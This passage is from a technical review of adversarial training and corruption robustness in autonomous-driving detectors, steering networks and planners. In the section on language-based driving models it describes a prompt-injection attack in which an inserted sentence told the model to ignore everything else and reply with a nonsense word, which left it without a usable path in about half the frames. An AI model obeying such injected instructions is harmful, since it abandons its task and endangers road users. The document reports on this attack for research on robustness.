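For detectors, the benchmark showed no correlation between attack and corruption scores. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the corruption score records only the worst case, and near-total failures in depth-based fog and motion blur brought it close to zero for every detector. The detector design TOOD shows more directly that the two kinds of robustness can differ. It withstood corruptions rather well, but its resistance to attack was relatively high with the Swin-B backbone and among the lowest with ConvNeXt-B.

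Transformer backbones did better than most convolutional ones under corruption in both tasks. This agrees with *SegFormer* (2021), which reported strong robustness for its own network on corrupted Cityscapes images. One convolutional network in its comparison scored 78.6 mIoU on clean images and between 10.8 and 68.0 on the sixteen corruptions.

Under whole-image attacks, however, the detectors with transformer backbones were about as robust as the convolutional ones or slightly more so, and large SegFormers had some resistance to ℓ2 attacks. In the 14-model study, SegFormer was weak when the attacker controlled only a small square, so which architecture resists attacks better depends on the attack. Rankings from general scenes may also not hold on streets, because corruption scores on ADE20K, where the benchmark ran most of its segmentation analysis, correlated only weakly with those on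 Cityscapes.

### Adding a defence to one model

Even a perfect correlation across models would not show what effect a defence has. The table gives invented scores for two networks and for an adversarially trained version of one of them.

| Network | Clean | Under attack | In fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| B, adversarially trained | 62 | 35 | 33 |

Network A beats network B both under attack and in fog, but adversarial training improves B under attack and makes it worse in fog. Comparing A with B doesn't show whether the training will improve both kinds of robustness, because whatever makes A better than B need not be what adversarial training changes.

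Adversarial training is also more complicated for a detector than for a classifier, because a detector's loss has two main parts:

$$L_{\text{det}} = L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{box}}$$

An attack that raises a detector's classification loss may make it mistake a pedestrian for background. An attack that raises the box loss may leave the pedestrian detected but in the wrong position, which could also misplace her on a bird's-eye-view map. Reviewing earlier research in *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors*, Kotyan and Vargas (2023) note that most attacks on detectors target only one of these losses, and they cite two defences that train on attacks against both.

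Kotyan and Vargas propose a training method meant to protect against both attacks and common corruptions. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar internal signals for altered copies of the same image and different signals for different images. The developer first perturbs a copy of an image so that the network confuses it with other images. Training then makes the signals for the clean and perturbed copies similar again, which should teach the network to suppress the perturbation's effect.

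Their reasoning assumes that weather is a milder, more common case than an attack, which is false when fog alters the image more than the attacker's budget allows. The method also combines adversarial perturbations with contrastive learning, and the contrastive learning might improve robustness on its own. A fair test would need a third detector with the same contrastive training but random perturbations of the same size. If it did as well in snow as the adversarial version, the adversarial perturbations would have contributed nothing beyond what random ones did.

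The closest controlled evidence for detectors comes from Yamada and Otani, who tested detectors with adversarially trained backbones. Under corruption, these detectors kept a slightly larger share of their clean score than detectors with standard backbones did, but their clean score was lower. This is weak evidence about a defended driving detector, because the images were everyday photographs and the final training on the detection task used no attacks.

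For segmentation, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* concludes in an appendix that adversarial training can make models more reliable under attack, though a large gap remains. This finding doesn't show how the models would perform in fog. The bird's-eye-view benchmarks also separate attacks from natural corruptions. Xie and colleagues chose natural corruptions for RoboBEV and describe a parallel study of similar models as mainly adversarial. Comparing a model's results across two such studies could add to the rankings, but it would not isolate the effect of a defence either.

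Small perturbations are a poor model of how natural conditions affect LiDAR. A LiDAR scan is a set of points in space, and an attacker might be allowed to move each point by a few centimetres. Heavy snow or fog can remove the points on a distant car and add false ones near the sensor, which no small movement of existing points can imitate. Training a detector against these small movements may therefore teach it nothing about missing points.

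RoboBEV tests its three camera-and-LiDAR models by simulating the failure of one sensor. For the camera, Xie and colleagues set every pixel to zero. For LiDAR, they kept only the points within 45 degrees of straight ahead, because performance dropped sharply when they removed every point. Models trained on both sensors can evidently come to depend heavily on LiDAR, a weakness that adversarial training on camera images would not address.

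### Simulated and recorded bad weather

Nearly all of these results rely on simulated corruptions, so their value for driving depends on how well the simulations predict performance in real weather. Michaelis and colleagues argued that higher scores on their simulated benchmark correlate with greater robustness to real rain, snow and fog. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* tested this relation on many segmentation models trained only on Cityscapes, using the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC). ACDC contains street images recorded at night and in fog, rain and snow, in places similar to those in Cityscapes.

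A model's average score over the fifteen simulated corruptions correlated very strongly with its score on ACDC. Scores on simulated snow alone also correlated strongly, but scores on simulated fog and brightness changes correlated only weakly. A companion paper, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), reports an even higher correlation for each model's score on its worst simulated corruption. Both papers conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones, so researchers don't need to collect images in real bad weather.

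That conclusion is reasonable for ranking ordinary models, but a correlation does not show how well they will perform. If three models score 30, 40 and 50 in simulation and 10, 20 and 30 in real weather, the correlation is perfect even though every model scores 20 points lower in real weather. Clean performance could also explain much of the correlation, since models that segment clean images better tend to score higher on both tests.

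The weak correlation for fog is hard to interpret because the analysis compares scores on simulated fog with the ACDC score for all conditions together, including night and snow. A model that handles real fog well but fails at night would weaken the correlation even if the simulated fog were realistic. Testing the simulation itself would require comparing scores on simulated fog with scores on the foggy ACDC images alone.

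Adversarial training could also make average corruption scores less reliable predictors of performance in real weather. In the frequency experiments on CIFAR-10, it raised average accuracy over the fifteen simulated corruptions but lowered accuracy in fog. If it had the same effect on a segmentation network, the higher average would predict a better ACDC score, though the network might do worse on the foggy images. A developer therefore can't infer from the correlation across ordinary models that a defence which raises the simulated average will help in real fog. To find out, the developer would have to test the standard and defended versions of the same network on recorded bad weather.

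## Experiments on models that steer or plan

Two groups have trained driving networks with and without attacks and compared the two versions in changed conditions, a comparison missing from the perception benchmarks. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* that networks with standard training drove best in summer, winter, autumn and at night. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that their form of adversarial training improved planning under attack and under simulated corruptions. The studies used very different networks, attacks and measures, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

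### Steering in four conditions

Lechner and colleagues trained networks to predict the curvature of the road ahead from images taken by a roof-mounted car camera. A human driver collected the images on a test track in summer and winter. The networks then steered a car in a closed-loop test in VISTA, a simulator that generates camera views from recordings of real drives.

The baseline was a convolutional network with 440,000 parameters. The team also tried a version with 7.7 million parameters, a vision transformer with 2.0 million, a smoother activation function, and stronger weight decay, which penalizes large parameters. Another variant used adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training. The ℓ∞ training budgets ranged from 0 (standard training) to 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

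Each network drove 400 times at each budget, 100 times in each condition. The summer and winter tests used recordings held out from training, and no network had trained on autumn or night images. A drive counted as a crash if the car left the road.

Most networks with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter drives without a crash. After adversarial training at the larger budgets, no network could drive safely even in these familiar seasons. The larger convolutional network and the transformer tolerated heavy adversarial training best. Stronger weight decay helped only at small budgets, and the smoother activation function made driving worse. Adversarial training harmed every network in autumn and at night, with the greater harm in autumn.

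This is the most direct evidence of failure (a) in a driving model, because the defended networks crash more often than the undefended ones under natural shifts, with no attacker present. The paper gives the crash counts only as a chart, but the difference is too large to be chance. Even 200 drives without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 1.5% per drive, which is precise enough to compare training methods but far too imprecise to judge whether a car is safe.

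The experiment also has a narrow scope. It measures how much the defence harms ordinary driving but not how well it protects against attacks, because no one attacked the networks during the drives. A network that is good at staying on the road may still fail to detect a pedestrian. The four conditions did not include fog, snowfall or a dirty lens.

The networks also had some built-in protection against changes in brightness and contrast. Lechner and colleagues rescaled every image to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If x̄ is the mean of an image's pixel values and s their standard deviation, uniform fog of density t cancels out:

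$$\frac{x'-\bar x'}{s'}=\frac{(1-t)x+t-\big((1-t)\bar x+t\big)}{(1-t)\,s}=\frac{x-\bar x}{s}$$

Rescaling also cancels uniform darkening, so the failures at night probably came from changes it can't undo, such as the uneven light of headlamps or a noisier image. It would not completely cancel real fog either, because more fog lies in front of distant objects than near ones. Rescaling can also amplify an attack. In half-density fog the standard deviation halves, so a perturbation that an attacker adds to the foggy image is twice as large after rescaling as it would be in clear air.

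Lechner and colleagues don't explain why the defended networks left the road. One possibility follows from the linear regression result of Moayeri and colleagues, in which adversarial training penalises large weights. A steering network with smaller weights reacts less to every image, which limits how far an attacker can move its output but may also make it underestimate bends. Suppose a bend has a radius of 50 metres, which is a curvature of 0.02 per metre, and the network predicts 0.016. After 20 metres the car is about 0.8 metres off its line:

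$$\tfrac12\,(0.020-0.016)\times 20^2 = 0.8$$

An average prediction error could hide this problem, because the car leaves the road in the bends and most of a recorded drive may be nearly straight.

### A robot that follows a person

The 2022 study repeated parts of an earlier experiment with a physical robot. Lechner and colleagues described the robot in their 2021 paper, which also contains the theorem on safety domains discussed above. The robot had four wheels, a camera and a laser scanner, and followed a person at a distance of about one metre. One network classified camera images as a gesture to start, a gesture to stop, or neither. A second network turned 541 laser distances into one of seven commands, such as "forward" or "stay".

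The team trained the gesture network with ℓ∞ budgets of 0 (the standard network), 1 and 2, and tested each version in seven situations. They counted only misread gestures that switched the robot on or off. The standard and budget-1 networks each made two such errors, and the budget-2 network made eighteen. Four of the situations involved a natural change in appearance: one with a surgical mask, one in direct sunlight and two with artificial lighting. Across these four, the standard network made no errors, the budget-1 network made one and the budget-2 network made eight.

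The budget-1 network's accuracy on ordinary validation images had also fallen, from 98.4% to 92.8%, but both networks made two errors in total on the robot. Lower accuracy on still images therefore doesn't necessarily mean worse behaviour, though two errors each are too few to show that the networks were equally good.

The robot trial at a budget of 2 shows the harm done by an unsuccessful defence, so its poor result is only limited evidence about adversarial training in general. To avoid overfitting 1,825 training images, the team retrained only the last few layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet. With a budget of 2, this training failed to make the network robust. It correctly classified only 32.5% of its own attacked training images, about what guessing among three classes would achieve.

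For the laser network, the team used safety domains instead of small perturbations. The mildest rule forbade "forward" whenever at least three neighbouring laser rays measured less than 20 centimetres. The second rule forbade it when a single ray did, and the third widened the range of distances allowed for the other rays. The standard network completed all seven situations, including narrow passages and parking in a garage. The networks trained under the three rules completed five, four and none, respectively. However, an attacker could make the standard network drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead, while the safety-trained networks were provably protected against this.

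In the 2021 paper, Lechner and colleagues also sort errors by where they occur. Transient errors are isolated mistakes among similar inputs that the network handles correctly, conditional errors affect a particular group of inputs, and systematic errors affect all inputs. They classify the misread gestures as transient because these errors were spread over all seven situations, and the laser failures as conditional because these occurred during forward driving, close to the forbidden cases. If the network failed in a situation under the mildest rule, the networks under both stricter rules failed there too.

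Driving software can discard a transient error by comparing several frames, but it can't correct a mistake that recurs in every frame of a narrow street. However, the evidence that the gesture errors were transient is weak. They occurred in every situation, which shows that they were widespread but not that neighbouring frames were correct.

In 2022, Lechner and colleagues returned to the gesture task with larger networks and retrained all the layers. They also collected 459 new test images like those the robot would see in use. The table shows accuracy on these images without an attack, and robust accuracy on separate validation images under an attack with a budget of 8. Both are percentages averaged over five training runs.

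| Network | Training | Robust accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Budget 2 | 55.3 | 76.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Budget 8 | 60.7 | 51.8 |
| ResNet-101 | Budget 8 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| ViT-Small | Standard | 0.8 | 94.1 |
| ViT-Large | Standard | 20.8 | 85.9 |
| ViT-Large | Budget 2 | 67.1 | 89.6 |
| ViT-Large | Budget 8 | 58.0 | 47.2 |
| ViT-Large | Budget 8 with AWP | 89.7 | 88.9 |

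The ResNet-101 row shows how robust accuracy can be misleading. About 45% of the original images and 41% of the new ones show neither gesture, so a network that always answered "neither" would score almost exactly what ResNet-101 did. No attack could change that network's answer, because it would ignore the image.

The last row shows the best result for adversarial training in either paper. ViT-Large, a transformer with 304 million parameters, kept high accuracy under attack and on the newly collected images. On the new images, it beat the same network with standard training but was about 5 points behind the smaller ViT-Small with standard training. AWP was essential at this budget, but it lowered ResNet-50's robust accuracy at a budget of 8 from 60.7% to 47.6%.

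The driving experiment didn't test this combination, since its transformer had 2.0 million parameters and it used AWP only with the small convolutional network. A much larger steering network with AWP might therefore lose less than the networks in VISTA did. The gesture result isn't enough to establish this, because the shift to new images was milder than the shift from summer and winter to night.

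Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The gesture table doesn't support that ratio. Training ResNet-50 with a budget of 2 lowered test accuracy by 17.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 53 points. In their introduction, they make a narrower comparison between the loss and the further improvements from larger networks and newer training methods. That comparison fits the laser task better. Enlarging the laser network from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters raised accuracy by at most a few points, while safety-domain training lowered it by several times as much. No safety-trained network reached the 80% accuracy that the robot needed.

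### Adversarial training for each part of a planner

Zhang and colleagues defended UniAD and VAD, two camera-only networks that are much larger than the steering networks. UniAD is an end-to-end model that tracks road users, maps the lanes, predicts how the scene will develop and plans a path. VAD does similar work but represents the scene with lines and arrows instead of a dense grid. The main measure is planning error, the average distance in metres between the planned positions and the human driver's recorded positions.

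Conventional adversarial training perturbs the camera image and lets the effects spread through the network. Zhang and colleagues' method, module-wise adaptive adversarial training (MA2T), also adds noise to the signals that enter the later modules. The tracking module, for example, passes its results to the prediction module, and MA2T perturbs them on the way. It chooses the noise to raise the loss of the whole system, not the loss of the module that receives it. In simplified form, with m modules, the training problem is

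$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,L_i(\theta,\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m)$$

Here δᵢ is the noise at the input of module i, Lᵢ is that module's loss, and wᵢ is the weight on that loss. The losses have different scales and shrink at different speeds, so with fixed weights a large mapping loss could dominate training while the planner remained easy to attack. MA2T therefore adjusts each weight during training according to how much that module's loss has fallen.

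Perturbing internal signals could plausibly also help in bad weather. Fog changes an image far more than a small perturbation budget allows, but it reaches the planner only as errors in the signals from earlier modules. If the injected noise resembles those errors, the planner may learn to tolerate them whatever their cause. RLAT, the perceptual method that Kireev and colleagues tested on photographs, also perturbs internal signals, but its advantage over ordinary adversarial training was less than a point.

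The table shows UniAD's planning error in metres, on clean images and under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget.

| Training | Clean | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.08 | 2.43 | 1.35 |
| MA2T | 1.28 | 1.72 | 0.44 |

MA2T cut the error under attack by 0.71 metres and raised the clean error by 0.20. If an attacker altered a share q of the frames, the two versions would have equal average error when

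$$1.08+1.35\,q = 1.28+0.44\,q, \qquad q\approx 0.22$$

When the share of attacked frames, q, is below about 22%, the undefended model is more accurate on average. Average accuracy is the wrong measure for a rare but deliberate attack, since an error in one chosen frame may cause a collision. But in ordinary traffic q is close to zero, so the comparison favours standard training.

Conventional adversarial training did worse for VAD, leaving it with a larger planning error than no defence even under the PGD ℓ∞ attack. MA2T improved on the undefended model, but by at most 0.11 metres according to Zhang and colleagues' table. In their text, they claim a gain of 0.58 metres for VAD, which may be relative to another defence.

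They also tested six natural corruptions on recorded drives and report that MA2T reduced planning error by an average of 0.15 metres. This is the main evidence that adversarial training can help a planner when there is no attacker. UniAD's error on clean images is 0.20 metres higher with MA2T than without it, so an error 0.15 metres lower under corruption would mean that corruption added 0.35 metres less error to the defended model, a considerable gain in resilience. But the results for individual corruptions appear only in a chart, and an average can combine a large gain under one corruption with a loss under another, as it did for noise and fog on CIFAR-10.

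### Inconsistencies in the MA2T results

Several details in the paper make these figures less reliable. One is the ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, whose size depends on the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, the attacker may change each value by up to 51 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, which is plainly visible and over six times the common budget of 8. If they run from 0 to 255, the budget is smaller than the step between adjacent pixel values.

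The ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets appear to be printed in reverse. A change of 0.2 at each of the 1,440,000 pixels of a 1600 by 900 image has these lengths:

$$\ell_1:\; 0.2\times 1{,}440{,}000 = 288{,}000 \qquad\qquad \ell_2:\; 0.2\times\sqrt{1{,}440{,}000} = 240$$

The paper lists an attack budget of 240 for ℓ1 and 288,000 for ℓ2. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 budget would let the attacker replace the whole image, while the ℓ1 budget would allow an average change of less than 0.0002 per pixel. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 results mean very little if the attacks used these values, but they are unaffected if the mistake is only in the printing. The ℓ∞ results above are unaffected either way.

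Some of VAD's planning errors are lower under attack than on clean images. This can happen even if the experiment is sound, because an attack on the combined loss may mostly disrupt mapping or tracking and have little effect on the planned path. But if the attack barely affects VAD's planning, the test can't show how well a defence protects it. For UniAD, the main tables give a planning error of 1.72 metres for MA2T under the PGD attack, while an ablation, which tests the method with parts removed, gives 1.23 metres for the complete method. If the lower figure is right, the defended model plans better under attack than on clean images.

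Zhang and colleagues also tested the models in the driving simulator CARLA. They report one of VAD's scores as 26.87 in the text and 35.39 in the table, a larger gap than many differences between driving models. The tables give no closed-loop results under natural corruption and no clean CARLA scores for the defended models, so readers can't tell whether MA2T makes a car drive worse when nobody attacks it, the same harm seen in the VISTA drives.

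MA2T's benefit to UniAD under the ℓ∞ attack is large with either of the two published figures, so none of this shows that the method fails. Its benefit under corruptions is much smaller, and errors of the size found elsewhere in the paper could erase it.

### Planning error and crashes

How much a gain of 0.15 metres matters depends on whether planning error predicts driving performance. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), which introduces a planner called BridgeAD, reports both for several undefended models in Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in CARLA. Bench2Drive measures driving performance with a driving score, where higher is better, and a success rate, which is the percentage of routes completed successfully.

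| Model | Planning error (m) | Driving score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.71 | 50.06 | 22.73 |
| UniAD | 0.73 | 45.81 | 16.36 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 42.35 | 15.00 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 64.22 | 33.08 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 40.70 | 15.00 |
| TCP-traj | 1.70 | 59.90 | 30.00 |

Planning error is a poor guide to driving performance here. A lower error goes with better driving among the first three models, but TCP and TCP-traj have the same error and driving scores 19 points apart. TCP-traj also drives much better than UniAD with more than twice the error, and DriveAdapter drives better than UniAD with a larger error. The last three models had an advantage in training because they learned from the internal signals of an expert driving model. This may explain why DriveAdapter and TCP-traj drive well, though TCP had the same advantage and has the lowest driving score in the table.

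Planning error does not account for the direction or timing of a mistake. An error of one metre could mean a path that ends harmlessly short on an empty road or one that ends too far left and could lead into oncoming traffic. Any difference from the human driver's path also counts as error, even if the model's path around a parked van is equally safe.

Adversarial training could affect a steering network's open-loop error and its driving performance differently. If it makes the network underestimate bends, the average error on a mostly straight recording would hardly change, but the car would leave the road. If it makes the network's output steadier from frame to frame, the car might drive better than its average error suggests. The VISTA results are closer to the first case, but Lechner and colleagues didn't publish the open-loop errors needed for a direct comparison.

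### Why the studies disagree

The table sets out the main differences between the experiments.

| | VISTA drives | Robot trials | MA2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Lechner and colleagues (2022) | Lechner and colleagues (2021) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Output | Road curvature | Gestures and movement commands | Planned path |
| Training budget | ℓ∞, 0 to 8 out of 255 | ℓ∞, 0 to 2 out of 255, or safety domains | ℓ∞ of 0.2, scale unclear, with noise in every module |
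| Natural changes | Autumn and night | Mask, sunlight, lighting, new surroundings | Six simulated corruptions |
| Measure | Drives that left the road | Misread gestures, completed situations | Planning error |
| Closed loop | Yes | Yes, on a physical robot | Only in CARLA, without corruption results |

The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest about performance on unaltered images from familiar conditions. Heavy adversarial training made cars crash in VISTA, and MA2T increased UniAD's clean planning error by almost a fifth. The gain for UniAD under attack doesn't contradict the VISTA results, because Lechner and colleagues didn't attack their networks during driving.

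The results disagree mainly about natural changes, and the choice of changes may explain part of the disagreement. Night alters a scene's light sources, colours and visible parts together, while a simulated corruption alters an otherwise familiar daytime image. In tests on photographs, adversarial training helped most with noise and blur, so an average that includes these corruptions could improve even if the training did nothing for a car at night.

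Model size and training method could explain another part of the difference. The steering networks were small, and larger ones were less affected. UniAD is far larger, and MA2T gives it a separate defence in each module. But VAD is also a large planner, and conventional adversarial training worsened its performance even under attack, so size alone does not ensure a benefit.

The choice of measure probably matters most. Lechner and colleagues would not have detected slightly larger errors in a defended network if the car stayed on the road. Zhang and colleagues would have recorded an improvement for a defended planner that stayed closer to the human path on average, even if it crashed in the few frames where precision mattered. Settling the question would require driving the standard and MA2T versions of UniAD through the same simulated routes without an attacker, in clear weather, fog and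 darkness. On the present evidence, the VISTA result deserves more weight for safety because it is based on driving failures, even though the networks tested were much simpler than those in modern cars.

### Undefended planners under attack and corruption

Other studies test driving models under both attacks and corruptions without adding a defence. *RobustE2E* (2024) examined four end-to-end systems under six attacks and 17 natural corruptions, each at five severity levels. One of the attacks targets each module separately, much as MA2T's training does. The attacks were white-box, meaning that the attacker knew the network's parameters, while the corruptions required no such knowledge. Comparing a planner's performance drops under attack and corruption can show which harms it more but, as with the rankings of detectors, not what adversarial training would change.

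Closed-loop tests under attack are rare. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran one in CARLA with attackers who did not know the driving model's parameters. The first attack uses sound waves to shake the camera and blur its images, the second uses electromagnetic interference to distort them, and the third uses a small digital perturbation to add ghost objects.

The first two attacks make security hard to separate from safety. A loudspeaker that shakes the camera produces much the same image as a rough road, and interference can resemble a faulty sensor. Training a model on blurred or distorted images might therefore protect it against these attacks better than training on small pixel changes would. *AD2* proposes a detector that warns of an attack and leaves the driving model unchanged. This avoids the loss in clean driving performance that adversarial training causes, but the car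 still needs a safe response after the warning.

### Driving models that use language

Some newer driving systems are vision-language models, which take images and a written prompt and produce text. The text can be a planned path, written as a list of coordinates. Attackers can alter the prompt as well as the images, but weather affects only the images.

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, built a benchmark that applies six sensor corruptions and five prompt corruptions to recorded nuScenes drives, with 5,689 frames for each type. The sensor corruptions were darkness, excessive brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur, at three severity levels. All but darkness affected the LiDAR as well as the camera.

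Liao and colleagues compared UniAD and VAD with three language-based designs. DriveVLM and OpenEMMA first describe the scene in words and then plan. Liao and colleagues rebuilt both on the same base model, so the results may differ from those of the original systems. RoboDriveVLM, their own design, plans directly from the images and can also use LiDAR and radar, whose data it converts into overhead pictures of the scene. The table gives planning errors in metres and collision rates in per cent, averaged over the severity levels. A collision means that the planned path would have hit something in the recording.

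| Model | Clean error | Fog error | Clean collisions | Fog collisions | Snow collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| RoboDriveVLM, all sensors | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

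In fog, UniAD's planning error rises by less than a quarter, but its collision rate more than quadruples. The two measures can therefore change by very different amounts even within an open-loop test, which is another reason to be cautious about MA2T's 0.15-metre gain. UniAD's clean error is much lower here than the 1.08 metres that Zhang and colleagues report. Planning errors from different papers are not directly comparable, because researchers average them over the planned path in different ways.

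Liao and colleagues conclude that the language-based models are more robust to sensor corruption. The collision rates in snow support this conclusion, but in fog VAD collides less often than DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, and its collision rate rises by a smaller proportion than DriveVLM's. OpenEMMA's collision rate hardly changes, which makes it look robust, but that rate was already more than four times UniAD's on clean images.

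A collision rate of 0.14% is about 8 of the 5,689 frames and 0.17% is about 10, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Liao and colleagues also stress that UniAD's collision rate under motion blur rises to 907% of its clean value. That rate is 1.18%, and UniAD's planning error under motion blur is 1.18 metres. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied one number into both tables.

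The full RoboDriveVLM's planning error rises sharply in severe darkness, which averages over severity hide. The error is 0.39 metres in mild darkness, 0.40 in moderate darkness and 0.91 in severe darkness, where the collision rate rises to 0.46%. Darkness is the only corruption that leaves the LiDAR intact, so the model evidently still depends on its cameras rather than relying on LiDAR alone.

The prompt corruptions include typing errors, missing words, a passenger's remarks and a driver's commands. Deleting words raised the collision rate of the camera-only RoboDriveVLM from 0.18% to 1.10%, more than any of the sensor corruptions did. The deliberate attack inserted a sentence instructing the model to ignore everything else and answer with a nonsense word. The full RoboDriveVLM then failed to produce a usable path in 2,916 frames, just over half of them. This attack needs no gradient or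 perturbation budget, and adversarial training on pixels would offer no obvious protection against it.

The usual scores miss this failure, because a frame without a path has no planning error and no collision. RoboDriveVLM's collision rate under the attack was 0.10%, lower than on clean data. Liao and colleagues therefore multiply the relative collision rate by a penalty:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{\text{collision rate under corruption}}{\text{clean collision rate}}\times\left(1+\frac{\text{invalid outputs}}{\text{all outputs}}\right)$$

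The penalty for missing outputs is too mild. A car that had no path half the time could not drive at all, yet with half the outputs missing, the penalty multiplies the score by only 1.5, so RoboDriveVLM ends up at 101%, almost the same as in undisturbed driving.

Liao and colleagues reduce the number of missing paths from 2,916 to 32 with test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model to the conditions it is running in without using labels. The model plans from the cameras alone, from the LiDAR alone and from all sensors together, and the adaptation trains it towards the answer with the highest probability. In fog, this lowers the collision rate from 0.17% to 0.14%, though the planning error rises slightly. The team adapted the model on 32 samples from the test data before measuring its performance, so it was already adjusted to the test conditions. A real car would have to adapt while driving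 into the fog, and a damaged sensor could lead the model to assign a high probability to a wrong answer and then train towards it.

A model may also seem robust to corrupted images because it hardly uses them. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) found that most vision-language models answered questions about driving scenes about as well with corrupted images as with clean ones. With no images at all, GPT-4o still scored about 95% as high as it did with clean images. The questions often include an object's position in the image and the camera that captured it, and a model can use these details to guess whether the object is moving.

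OpenEMMA's results may have a similar cause. Its input includes the car's speed and curvature over the past five seconds, and its planning error stays between 1.08 and 1.10 metres under all six sensor corruptions. A model that mostly continued the car's recent motion would show the same pattern. Replacing the images with blank ones is a simple way to test for this. *Bridging Past and Future* reports that blank images raised BridgeAD's planning error from 0.59 to 2.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%, so that planner does depend on the images. Robustness results for a driving model are hard to interpret without such a test. Defended models need it too, since adversarial training can also reduce a network's response to its input.

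Researchers have begun to examine vision-language-action models, which reason in words and produce driving commands. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tests them with perturbed sensor data and notes that earlier weather studies did not measure how a corrupted image affects the reasoning and, through it, the planned path. It also cites an experiment on robot arms with 17 kinds of perturbation, in which the part of the model that produces movements was the most vulnerable. If the same is true of driving models, protecting only the image-processing layers would leave the most vulnerable part undefended.

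*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates models with at most 10 billion parameters on corrupted camera images, including Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model designed with production cars in mind. The study measures how accurate the models' answers are and whether their confidence matches that accuracy. It also tests a method that strengthens the models' attention to the image during use. If a model's confidence fell when fog made its answers less reliable, the car could slow down or hand over control. But the tests score answers to questions, and a model that correctly identifies a crossing pedestrian may still plan a path that doesn't stop for her.

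## Experiments with training built around weather and sensor faults

Adversarial training protects a model only against the kinds of changes the developer lets the attacker make. To prepare a model for bad weather, the training algorithm can search for the worst snowfall, blur or loss of colour instead of the worst tiny change to each pixel. Some researchers have tried this on traffic signs and steering, while others repair or adjust a model as it runs. These methods mostly raise scores in the conditions their developers prepared for. How much they help in other conditions is less clear, and cars will meet dirt, glare and damage that developers did not anticipate.

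### Searching over weather instead of pixels

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, replaced the added perturbation with a function G. It takes an image x and a setting z and returns the same scene in different conditions. Ordinary adversarial training is on the left below and their version is on the right:

$$\min_\theta\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]\qquad\qquad \min_\theta\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{z\in\mathcal Z}L(\theta,\,G(x,z),\,y)\Big]$$

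𝒵 is the set of settings the attacker may choose from. The left-hand problem is a special case of the right-hand one, where G adds z to the image and 𝒵 is the perturbation budget.

The uniform white fog described earlier is another simple G, with density t as its only setting. If t can reach 0.5, the fog can change pixels by as much as a pixel-by-pixel attacker would need to turn every image the same grey. The fog attacker can't do this, because t applies to the whole image and every difference between a pedestrian and her background keeps at least half its size. The search therefore covers large changes, but only in a few directions.

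No formula turns an image of a dry street into one of a snowy street, so Robey and colleagues learn G from unlabelled images of both conditions. For G, they use MUNIT, a network that translates images from one condition to another, and they finish training it before training the classifier. Ideally, changing z then varies the snow in the image from a dusting to a blizzard.

Three algorithms approximate the inner maximum. Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws settings at random and trains on all the resulting images. Model-based robust training (MRT) draws k random settings and keeps the one with the highest loss. Model-based adversarial training (MAT) follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the setting z, as PGD does with pixel values. All three also train on the original images.

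MRT probably behaves much like random augmentation, because its search for hard settings is weak. In the published pseudocode, each draw gives every image in a batch its own random setting, and the algorithm keeps the draw with the highest total loss. Suppose an image's loss has a standard deviation of s across settings. Choosing the hardest of ten settings for each image would raise the average loss by about 1.5s. In a batch of 64, the hard and easy settings mostly cancel out, so choosing between ten whole draws raises it by only about 0.2s.

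Robey and colleagues tested the method on CURE-TSR, a set of traffic-sign images with simulated corruptions at five severity levels. For each corruption, they learned G from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2 and trained the classifier on labelled clear images. The two comparison networks also had labelled images at level 2. The table shows percentage accuracy at level 5, which none of the networks had trained on.

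| Corruption | Standard training | Adversarial training on pixels | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| Haze | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| Loss of colour | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 |

MRT gains 8 to 23 points over standard training, even though its classifier had no labelled examples of the corruption. Pixel-based adversarial training does worse than standard training in rain and much worse without colour, but it helps in haze, where it scores 83.8% at level 3 against 55.2% for standard training. The haze result differs from the losses in fog on CIFAR-10, perhaps because these networks had already trained on mild haze.

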